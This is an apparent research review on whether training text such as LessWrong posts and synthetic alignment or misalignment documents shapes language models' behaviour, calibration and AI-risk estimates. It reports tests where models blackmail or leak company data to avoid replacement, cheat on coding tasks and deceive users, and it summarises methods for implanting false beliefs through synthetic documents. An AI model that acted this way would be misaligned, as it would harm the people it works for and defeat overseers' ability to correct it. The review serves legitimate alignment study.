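OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeats part of this experiment with a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the alignment documents (about 340 million tokens), another on as many misalignment documents, and a third on neither. They then post-trained all three for reasoning. This included reinforcement learning, in which the models attempted mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems and training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

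On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three models ranked as expected: the copy trained on alignment documents chose the aligned action most often, and the copy trained on misalignment documents least often. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the models in the original study had, which left less room for improvement.

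The researchers then ran seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception, and another checked whether the model would blackmail a person who was about to replace it. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five tests. The copy trained on alignment documents did better on the blackmail test, and the copy trained on misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

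The two studies largely agree where they overlap. Both found effects on the multiple-choice questions and signs that the effects weaken as the tests become less similar to the training documents. The disappointing results came from chat and agent tests that Tice and colleagues had not run, partly because their models were too small for agent tasks. But the OpenAI models also reasoned before answering and had much more demanding post-training, so the tests' dissimilarity to the documents may not be the only reason the effects disappeared.

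OpenAI concludes that the documents did not meaningfully improve the model's alignment, and that further reinforcement learning mattered more on every test far from the documents' subject. It also lists reasons the method might still work. For example, 340 million tokens may be too few, or midtraining may be too late for the effects to survive reinforcement learning. Supporters of the method can point out that the differences on multiple-choice questions survived heavy reinforcement learning, and that the copy trained on alignment documents did best on two of the agent tests. The documents covered a limited set of situations, and new ones written with agents in mind might do better.

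On every chat test, both document-trained models scored at least as well as the copy that had seen neither set. Opposite examples thus had much the same effect, which doesn't fit the idea that a model copies the AIs it reads about. The OpenAI researchers suggest that the documents made alignment more salient to the model, whatever the AI in them did. A forum that discusses deception at length might similarly make a model quicker to recognise deception without making it more deceptive, which would be closer to importing a topic than a belief.

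### Whether post-training swamps earlier text

Some alignment researchers argue that post-training will overwhelm any tendency a model picks up from earlier text. Suppose a model could become one of two characters, honest or deceptive, and grim writing about AI quadruples the odds of the deceptive one. Suppose also that the honest character is twice as likely as the deceptive one to give the reply that a post-training example rewards. Each such example then halves the odds of the deceptive character. Two examples cancel the effect of the grim writing, and 20, far fewer than post-training uses, cut the odds about a million-fold.

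The argument assumes that the two characters would reply differently. If both would solve a mathematics problem in the same way, training on a million such problems would not change their relative odds. Many characters may fit all the post-training data equally well, and earlier training text could then determine which of them the model becomes. For example, a good answer to a coding question reveals almost nothing about the writer's view of AI risk, so training on coding answers should not remove an imported view, though training on answers about AI risk probably could.

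*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that earlier text can determine what later training leaves open. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on synthetic documents discussing a different spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

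The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these new preferences less strongly. The conversations were compatible with both explanations, and the earlier documents determined which one the model extended to other subjects.

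The team also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The researchers wrote a spec explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, trained two models on documents about the spec, and fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed it. The rate of harmful choices fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

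Much more fine-tuning narrowed the advantage. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written-out reasoning eventually matched the combined method, and both made almost no harmful choices. This fits the claim that post-training can outweigh the effect of earlier text when it covers the relevant behaviour thoroughly. However, because both methods score almost perfectly, the test can't show whether they still differ.

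For a high-virtue corpus, hedging could have the same role as the cheese preferences in Li and colleagues' experiment. Suppose post-training rewards an assistant for saying how sure it is. That habit fits a cautious scientist, a professional forecaster or a LessWrong member equally well. If most of the hedged prose in midtraining came from LessWrong, the assistant might also take on other views common there. Li and colleagues did not test this, and their documents stated outright why the assistant should have its preferences. Forum posts would only imply a connection between hedging and opinions about AI, so the effect would probably be weaker.

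### How large a dose the forums could supply

How much these experiments matter for forum text depends partly on how much of it there is. By May 2026, LessWrong had about 46,000 public posts averaging 1,324 words and 906,000 comments averaging 106 words, or about 157 million words in total. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of writing from forums, papers and transcripts, mostly about AI alignment, that has 89.2 million tokens in 53.6 million words, or about 1.67 tokens per word. At that rate, the LessWrong archive is about 260 million tokens.

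The Alignment Forum, a smaller curated site for technical research, would add little because its posts generally also appear on LessWrong. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues counted 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 28,252 LessWrong articles.

The table gives the archive's share of three training mixtures of fixed size. The first column of figures shows the share if the model trains on the whole archive once, which is the archive's natural weight if the mixture contains every post and comment.

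| Training mixture | Natural weight | 10 times the weight | 100 times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern pretraining, 6 trillion tokens | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Pretraining by Tice and colleagues, 500 billion tokens | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Modern midtraining, 100 billion tokens | 0.26% | 2.6% | 26% |

Even at 100 times its natural weight in modern pretraining, the archive's share of the data would be below the 1% that Tice and colleagues used. Reaching 1% would take about 230 passes over the archive, and the Olmo 3 team capped repetition at seven. In midtraining, four passes are enough to reach 1%.

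The shares overstate how much of the mixture is writing about AI risk, because much of the forum's archive covers other subjects. If half of the archive were about AI, all the figures would halve. But a filter for honest reasoning could raise the forum's share of the text on AI risk far more than its share of the whole mixture.

In absolute terms, the 500 million tokens in the late runs by Tice and colleagues equal about two passes through the LessWrong archive. OpenAI's 340 million equal 1.3 passes, and Li and colleagues needed only 41 million tokens of documents in their experiments on harmful choices, less than a sixth of the archive. Nobody has established whether a fixed number of tokens has the same effect in a larger mixture, and Tice and colleagues list this as an open question. If the effect is the same, one or two passes through the archive might have some influence even in a much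 larger run.

Using the blocklist to remove writing about AI from pretraining almost halved misaligned choices on held-out questions. This was the study's only comparison that tested existing web text instead of synthetic documents. It suggests that ordinary writing about AI affects how a model predicts AIs will behave, but it can't show how much of that effect, if any, came from forums. The blocklist removed about 46 billion tokens, including science fiction, news stories and technical pages about neural networks. Even if the blocklist removed the entire LessWrong archive, the archive would have made up less than 1% of those tokens.

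### Synthetic stories and forum arguments

Training on forum arguments may affect a model quite differently from training on the same amount of synthetic stories about AI behaviour. The stories show an AI making a particular choice in a particular situation, and thousands of them repeat that choice. A forum post is more likely to argue about how probable a kind of behaviour is, what evidence bears on it and how to prevent it, and commenters often disagree. A model will learn a simple pattern for how AIs behave much more readily from the stories than from the arguments.

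Forum posts, however, are more likely than stories to influence a model's stated views. They often contain explicit estimates, such as "I'd put the risk at 20%", which a model could repeat when someone asks about AI risk. A story about an AI that leaks company data contains no estimate of how likely that is. The experiments may therefore overstate how much forum text would change a model's behaviour, and they provide little evidence about how much it would change the model's stated views.

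Tice and colleagues have released their models, so part of this gap would be easy to close. A researcher could ask each model how likely various AI disasters are and compare the answers with its choices in the test. If the models trained on misalignment documents made more misaligned choices but gave the same risk estimates as the baseline, the training would have changed their behaviour without changing their stated beliefs about risk. Testing the effect of forum arguments would require new midtraining, with one copy of a model trained on LessWrong posts about AI and another on equally careful posts by sceptics of AI risk.

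The effect of posts about AI risk on a model's behaviour would be hard to predict from their text. A post that explains why an AI might deceive its developers usually treats the deception as a problem to be prevented. A model trained on that post could learn that AIs deceive people, that they shouldn't, or only that members of the forum where it appeared worry about it.

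## Studies of whether models learn calibration from careful prose

A developer who upweights careful prose hopes to improve the model's calibration and accepts some risk of importing a community's beliefs. Calibration may not improve, because a model can learn where careful writers hedge without learning how likely its own answers are to be right.

### Hedges that fit the author but not the model

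A calibrated model has to hedge according to how likely its own answers are to be right, but the hedges in its training text reflect what each author knew. A scientist who counted 212 participants in her survey reports that number without hedging. A model trained on the number only once among trillions of words may be close to guessing when it repeats it, yet nearly every sentence of this kind in its training text is unhedged.

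Suppose ten authors each make one claim. Five report a detail of their own work without hedging. The other five predict the result of next year's election in their country and say "probably", which counts here as 80%. A developer later asks a model the ten questions these claims answer, and the model gives its own answers but hedges exactly as the authors did. Its training text included many reports of the election results, but it learned only two of the five details.

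| Claims | Stated confidence | Authors right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five details of the authors' own work | 100% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Five election predictions | 80% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The authors' calibration error is 0. The model's is

$$\tfrac{5}{10}\,|1.0-0.4|+\tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8-1.0|=0.4$$

The model's Brier score is 0.32, compared with 0.08 for the authors. It would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. To be calibrated, the model would have to hedge where the authors were certain and stop hedging where they were unsure.

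Pretraining doesn't teach this correction. A pretrained model's uncertainty appears in the probabilities it gives to possible next words. If nothing it has learned settles whether the survey had 212 or 221 participants, its best prediction gives each number half the probability. Training never rewards it for writing "probably 212", because the scientist didn't write that. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do".

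The example is deliberately unfavourable to copied hedges. Authors and models often find the same questions hard, such as the causes of an obscure war, and on those questions a copied hedge would be roughly right.

Even an author's hedges only roughly indicate what the author knew. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, and they hedge more when speaking to a boss or teacher.

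### Where models get their hedges

Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in 10,000 examples from each of four post-training datasets. Strengtheners such as "I am sure" outnumbered weakeners such as "might" in all of them except Tülu 3. But most of the expressions in every dataset except Aya were neutral or ambiguous, so classifying them differently could change the balance.

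They also compared several collections of text with the answers of six commercial models. Expressions that were common in the text tended to be common in the answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on these collections, but the result suggests that adding careful prose to the training text would change which hedges a model uses.

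A more direct method traces a model's stated confidence back to its training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) starts with a question, the model's answer and its stated confidence. It retrieves ten training examples worded like the question and answer, and ten worded like the expression of confidence, then estimates which group influenced the stated confidence more. If a model based its confidence on what it had learned about the subject, the first group should have more influence. It often didn't, which suggests that models partly imitate the language of certainty.

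Post-training may then remove many of the hedges. Ulmer and colleagues describe evidence that reward models, which score an assistant's replies during post-training, give higher scores to unhedged statements and can give hedged ones negative scores. Reward models learn from people's preferences between replies, and those preferences seem to favour confidence. Stated percentages may fare better than verbal hedges, since one study in the review found that models' percentages became better calibrated after this kind of training. A developer who added careful prose in midtraining would therefore need to measure hedging and calibration again after post-training.

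### Whether hedges track confidence or accuracy

Several recent studies tested whether a model's hedges match its confidence or its accuracy. All of them used finished models, and none varied the amount of careful prose in training. They can therefore only show the results of ordinary training, which already includes a lot of hedged text.

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked the model each question several more times and measured what share of the new answers contradicted each sentence in the original answer. If 20% did, they set the model's internal confidence in that sentence at 0.8. They defined the value of a hedge as the average confidence of the sentences that contained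 it.

These values were fairly stable within one set of questions. A hedge's value differed from the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge by an average of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied values from one set of questions to another, the average difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so the same hedge could indicate different levels of confidence in a history quiz and a science quiz.

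The hedges' values also differed little from one another. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was only 8% to 29% of the average, even though the model's confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked the hedges across sets came from counting "no hedge" as one of the expressions. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it did not fall for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Most of the models they reported had learned when to hedge better than which hedge to use.

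Larger models used hedges more consistently but did not distinguish between them any better. Telling a model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty made the differences between hedges even smaller.

Consistency is an imperfect measure of confidence, however, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions, then collected three more answers to each question. All three additional answers matched the original wrong answer for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

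Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared models' hedges directly with their accuracy. They trained a small program on people's ratings of how confident various phrases sound, and used it to score how confident each answer sounded. They asked models factual questions, once with no added instructions and once with an instruction to hedge when unsure. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult questions. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

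| Model | Calibration error, no instruction | Calibration error, told to hedge | Discrimination, no instruction | Discrimination, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Part of the fall in calibration error would come from simply hedging every answer more, because GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of these questions right. If it always sounded certain, its calibration error would be 0.8. Adding the same "probably" to every answer would lower the error to 0.6 but would not improve the discrimination score, because every answer would still sound equally confident. The discrimination score rose in all three models, which shows that they placed at least some of the extra hedges on answers that were more likely to be wrong.

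A developer who tested a high-virtue corpus on an already overconfident model could make the same mistake. Any increase in hedging would reduce the calibration error, so the developer should also check whether discrimination improved. The result also gives some reason to hope that training on careful prose could help, because these models had information about their own reliability that they didn't use until prompted to. But a single instruction requires far fewer resources than a new training run and doesn't import a community's opinions.

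Models also change their hedging for reasons unrelated to what they know. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different imagined settings, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Models playing a citizen addressing a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty, but in a neutral setting most models expressed doubt in words, in numbers, or not at all. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, calibration errors reached 44% in some settings. In some cases models used confident wording only for correct answers and hedges only for wrong ones, and in others they did nearly the reverse. Because the questions were identical, the settings must have caused much of this variation. A model that has learned to hedge like a forum member might likewise hedge more in conversations that resemble a forum, whether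 or not it knows less about the subject.

Short factual answers differ greatly from the essays that make up much of a careful corpus. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four recent models. He distinguished markers that tie a claim to evidence or limit its scope, such as "some studies suggest", from what he calls performed hesitancy, which sounds uncertain without saying what is in doubt, as in remarks about how complex an issue is. The models' texts contained about twice as much performed hesitancy per sentence as the human texts. They also used more rhetorical devices than their markers of evidence seemed to justify.

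The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because they were instructed to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, and the human writers were not. Some of the performed hesitancy may be what a model produces when asked to sound uncertain. The study also didn't check whether the claims were true. But it identifies a kind of text that a scorer for honest reasoning might reward by mistake, and a model trained on the highest-scoring text would then produce more of it.

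### Whether numbers work better than words

Models seem to do better when they state their confidence as a number. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the two models' stated percentages had discrimination scores of 0.956 and 0.937 after the team corrected errors in the answer key. But these scores rest on only 17 wrong answers between the two models, and the questions were fairly easy. Rewording the request for a percentage without changing its meaning moved the number by an average of 4 to 8 points. In a smaller check on claims about people's lives, the models were only modestly more confident in claims that sources supported than in claims that sources contradicted.

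Small models do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters give close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The paper also cites other researchers who found that a model's internal signal for how likely an answer is to be correct is unrelated to its signal for how much confidence it states. If that holds generally, training on careful prose could change the confidence a model states without making use of its internal signal for correctness.

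Forum members often write percentages, so a model trained on their text might learn to state numbers, which are easier to check than words. But a model that learned to write "75%" wherever a forecaster would have written it would be repeating the forecaster's estimate, so it would have the same problem as the model in the invented example.

### Claims that lose their qualifiers

A model might also learn a claim from careful text without learning its hedge. Suppose a community's members make 100 claims, each with a "probably" that means 70%, and 70 of the claims are true. The members' calibration error is 0. A model that learned all 100 claims and stated them as certain would have a calibration error of 0.3, and it would state the community's beliefs with more confidence than the community does.

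The closest evidence comes from experiments that implant false claims in models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 false claims. For each claim, they used 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as a wrong result for a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas, and others egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

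They then tested how deeply the model had absorbed each claim. For example, a model trained on the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The trained models generally used the implanted claims in such tasks and defended most of them in a four-turn debate with another model. Telling a model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should rely on common sense, only slightly reduced its agreement with the claim.

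Slocum and colleagues also tried adding disclaimers that the documents' content was false. The models still took up the plausible claims, and the disclaimers helped only with the egregious ones. Calling a claim false qualifies it much more strongly than "probably" does, so if training can fail to teach a model the disclaimer, it could presumably fail to teach it the "probably", especially when the claim already seems plausible. However, the documents in this experiment were built around the claim and supported it in detail, and a disclaimer has little force against pages of supporting evidence. A forum post usually places its hedges next to the claims they qualify and explains the reasons for doubt, which may make a model more likely to learn the hedges along with the claims.

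Other results from the same study suggest that hedged text would implant a claim less strongly. The team started with documents that were vague about the claim and sometimes inconsistent with it. Making them more direct and consistent greatly increased the model's agreement with the claim, while making them more realistic had little effect. Forum discussions are often indirect, and commenters contradict one another, so a model might need more text to adopt a community's claims. It could still drop the hedges from any claims it did adopt.

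The amount of text would probably not be an obstacle. Agreement with a false claim usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. That is less than 2% of the LessWrong archive, though those tokens would be a far smaller share of the text in midtraining than they were here.

The study is also relevant to whether models learn more from careful prose. In the earlier experiment with random tags, a model learned more from definitions that carried a tag it had learned to associate with reliability. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. None of these changes affected how well the model learned the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced the model's agreement with the claim on some tests, but that rewrite changed more than the text's apparent credibility. Famous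 names are only one sign of reliability, so hedges and detailed citations might still have an effect.

The form of a qualifier may also affect whether a model learns it. In "I'd put the risk at 20%", the number is part of the claim, so a model that remembers the claim will probably remember a number. In "AI will probably cause mass unemployment", a model can drop "probably" and still have a complete sentence. Wikipedia usually qualifies claims by attributing them, as in "opponents attribute the fall to rebuilt junctions", and a model could lose the attribution by remembering only that the junctions caused the fall. A researcher could compare the three forms by training copies of a model on the same made-up claim, giving each copy a different qualifier (a percentage, a hedge word or an attribution), and then asking each copy how likely the claim is.

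### Calibration trained from outcomes

A developer can instead train calibration directly, by asking a model questions with known answers and rewarding it for stating the right level of confidence. This requires a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average reward to a model that states its true chance of being right. Subtracting the Brier score from 1 gives such a rule. For an answer with stated confidence $q$ and outcome $o$ (1 if correct, 0 if not), the reward is

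$$R=1-(q-o)^2$$

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being correct, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$

The model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is smallest when $q=p$. The rule $1-|q-o|$ doesn't have this property, though it looks just as sensible. The table shows the average reward for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward with the squared difference | Reward with the plain difference |
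|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the plain difference, a model earns most by claiming to be certain. Training on it would produce overconfidence.

The squared rule has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get the full reward every time. Adding a point for a correct answer closes the loophole. Without the constant, the reward becomes $o-(q-o)^2$, which averages $p^2$ when the model is honest about its confidence. This grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most reliable answer and stating how reliable it is. An absurd answer with 0% confidence now gets nothing, compared with an average of 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct.

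Some of the calibration methods that Ulmer and colleagues review estimate a model's confidence, for example from how consistent its answers are, and then fine-tune the model on answers with matching hedges or percentages. Others use reinforcement learning to reward agreement between stated confidence and correctness. One trains a speaker model with a second model as its listener, and favours replies that lead the listener to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Of the 53 papers in the review, 78% relied on prompting and 14% on supervised fine-tuning, so training methods had received relatively little attention by mid-2025.

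The results so far are mixed. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to hedge according to its confidence, which improved its calibration and discrimination on several sets of questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched the consistency of its answers. The preregistered version failed, and the method worked only after the researchers changed it in light of the results.

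Resolved forecasting questions, like quiz questions, have known answers against which a developer can score the model's probabilities. Each question must have resolved after the model's training text ends, because otherwise the model may remember the answer. These questions are much scarcer than trivia, but they test judgement about uncertain events, which is closer to what careful writers try to do.

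Neither kind of training needs much prose from any community. The feedback comes from comparing the model's answers with the facts, so it depends on what the model knows, not on what an author knew. A forecasting question takes one or two sentences, and its outcome is a yes or a no. The developer can leave out the forecasters' rationales, along with their vocabulary and opinions. To turn percentages into ordinary language, the developer could write a short list of equivalents, such as "probably" for 65% to 85%. Questions written entirely by forum members might still make a model raise their favourite topics more often.

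Nobody can yet score a forecast about whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, so a developer would have to hope that calibration learned from quizzes and short-term forecasts carries over to such questions. Liu and Cohan found that hedges change their meaning between sets of questions, which is a reason to doubt that it would, though they didn't test models trained this way. Scoring rules reward only stated confidence and correct answers. A model could earn a perfect reward without citing a source or describing an opponent's view fairly, so a developer who wanted those habits would still need examples of them or a separate way to reward them.

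## Surveys of people and observations of finished models

People who try hard to reason well give very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and there are no outcomes yet to check them against. Surveys can show how much the rationalist community's estimates differ from those of other informed people. The smaller the difference, the less we can infer about a finished model's training text when its answers express worry about such a catastrophe.

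### Estimates from people

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed the 1,321 answers. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

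Wording affects even researchers' answers. The survey randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the extinction question, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the version, according to the methods *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. In a discussion of a post by AI Impacts, one reader supposed that they were three times as likely to reply as the others. In that case, the 40% of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction would represent only about 20% of all researchers. The factor of three is a guess, but a bias of that size would be hard to rule out.

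LessWrong's users run their own informal survey in most years. In 2024, 236 of them estimated the probability of a global catastrophe, not specifically one caused by AI. The median was 30%. A quarter of respondents said 10% or less, and another quarter said 65% or more. In 2023, the median for a question with almost the same label was 65%, but the organiser marked the 2024 version as "fixed". The earlier question may have asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so the two figures don't show that users became less worried.

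People who work on AI risk give similar numbers. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an older survey, received replies from 44 of about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI. The median answers to its two questions about AI were 20% and 30%. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

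| Group | Subject of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 16% |
| LessWrong users, 2024 | Global catastrophe, cause not specified | 30% | 39% |
| People working on AI risk, older survey | Two questions about long-term risk from AI | 20% and 30% | About 30% and 40% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, cause not specified | 25% | 34% |

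Only the first and third rows are about AI alone, so the table exaggerates the gap between LessWrong and the researchers by an unknown amount. The groups also overlap a good deal. Plenty of researchers gave answers above 30%, and at least a quarter of the LessWrong respondents put the risk of all catastrophes combined at 10% or less, so their estimates for AI alone can be no higher. Individuals differ even more, with published estimates in early 2023 by people who took the risk seriously ranging from 2% (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) to more than 90% (Yudkowsky). Belief in high AI risk is therefore community-specific only in the loose sense that it is more common on LessWrong than among AI researchers. The community has no single estimate that a model could pick up.

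### Why good forecasters can disagree

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported on in 2023, their estimates of AI risk were roughly an order of magnitude lower than those of domain experts, as Kauk notes. LessWrong's members also value calibration, yet their estimates are high. This suggests that a commitment to calibration doesn't determine what someone will think about AI risk.

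An invented example shows how that is possible. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new technologies cause a disaster. One forecaster gives every technology a 2% chance. A second gives 20% to 50 that look unusual and about 1% to the other 950. If ten of the disasters come from the 50 and ten from the 950, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, although they differ by a factor of ten on each of the unusual technologies. The second has a slightly better Brier score (0.018 against 0.020), but nobody could know this until the outcomes were known. Much of the argument about AI is over whether it is one of the unusual technologies.

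The tournament is still a poor test of what calibration norms do, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on questions that resolve quickly, where predicting little change is usually accurate. The experts knew more about the subject but had no comparable record of accuracy, and some may have entered the field because they were already worried. A better test would be to teach calibration to a random half of a group with similar knowledge, then ask everyone about AI risk.

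Valuing calibration doesn't make people calibrated, either. The 2024 LessWrong survey asked users to estimate the number of railway stations in greater Tokyo and give the probability that they were within 10% of the right figure. On average they gave themselves a 20% chance, and none of them was that close. A year earlier they had given themselves a 22% chance on the weight of a Mars rover, and 12% were close enough. Two questions are far too few to judge how well calibrated the users are, especially since one misleading fact can throw off everyone's answer.

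Exposure to the arguments might explain some of the disagreement among experts about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29 for the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

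Field's sample can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or worry leads people to learn the arguments. Only about one respondent in ten was a safety researcher, and most of those came through a single AI safety fellowship, which presumably attracted people who already took the subject seriously. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning than the other respondents, who were less familiar with the safety arguments.

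### Is high AI risk part of rationalist identity?

Some critics, including at least one superforecaster, think that rationalists' views on AI risk have become part of their group identity. They describe a small community that tends to look down on outsiders, and such groups have a poor record of weighing evidence fairly when it bears on their defining beliefs. The same superforecaster accepts that rationalists know more about AI risk than most superforecasters do, and had moved somewhat towards the rationalists' view.

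Defenders reply that a community that admires people for changing their minds should correct its mistakes more often than most. They also expect people who have studied a question for years to disagree with people new to it. Low estimates may also be biased. Assuming that the future will resemble the past works well for most forecasting questions, but it might fail badly for a technology with no close precedent.

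Specialists' long study of AI risk lends less support to their views than it seems to, because people who already find the arguments convincing are more likely to specialise. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the arguments and 200 are convinced. Half of the convinced go on to specialise, along with 5% of the rest. Of the resulting 140 specialists, 100, or 71%, are convinced, compared with 20% of the original group, even though study changed nobody's mind. The same sorting probably happens in many fields. It doesn't make the specialists wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had started out undecided.

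The survey also weakens the charge of group identity. A quarter of LessWrong's respondents put the risk of any global catastrophe at 10% or less, which would be unlikely if a high estimate were a condition of belonging. The survey can't rule out some pressure to conform, because people with unpopular views may have left the forum or may write less there.

For a developer, this argument bears more on how bad an imported belief would be than on whether a model would import it, because the forum's text is the same whether its members reached their views through study or loyalty.

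### What 241 models answer

On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the AI researchers' question, word for word, to many language models and analysed the answers from 241 of them, made by 33 developers. Each model had to give a probability, a 90% interval around it and a short explanation, and choose the most likely of four causes. Kauk asked each model five times and averaged the results.

The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much: their standard deviation was 23.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the models. The models' median is twice the researchers' median but well below the researchers' mean. It is a third of the LessWrong median and less than half of the summit attendees', though neither of those questions was specific to AI. The tournament's superforecasters gave roughly a tenth of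 the experts' figure, which is almost certainly lower than the models'.

When asked about the cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competition between developers or countries in 10%, and accidents within organisations or deliberate misuse in almost none. LessWrong's writers have worried about loss of control since the beginning, so this looks more like the forum's influence than the 10% does. But the models had to assume that AI had already led to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and losing control of AI is close to what "disempowerment" means. Kauk also had no human answers to the question about causes, so nobody can tell whether 88% is unusual.

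The models' average of 10% could have come from several sources, and the average alone can't show which. The models may have drawn on the polls themselves, which are published with the exact question that Kauk used. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The models may also have blended different groups' views. Giving the LessWrong median of 30% a weight of one-fifth and the researchers' median of 5% a weight of four-fifths produces exactly 10%. But they could have reached 10% without any contribution from LessWrong, by repeating the answer researchers gave to a different wording of the question.

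Post-training could also produce a figure like this, because an assistant that has learned to avoid sounding alarmist or dismissive might give a moderate number whatever its earlier training text contained. The 241 models also provide far fewer than 241 independent data points, because developers use much of the same web text and similar post-training methods. Kauk therefore describes the models' position as unlikely to be an independent judgement.

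The survey used only one prompt, in English. Asking five times evens out random variation, which was considerable. In a single run, only about 54% of the variation in estimates reflected stable differences between models and settings. But repeating the prompt doesn't show what a different wording would do. Rewording moved the percentages in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test by several points, and a shift that large could take a model from one side of Kauk's distribution to the other.

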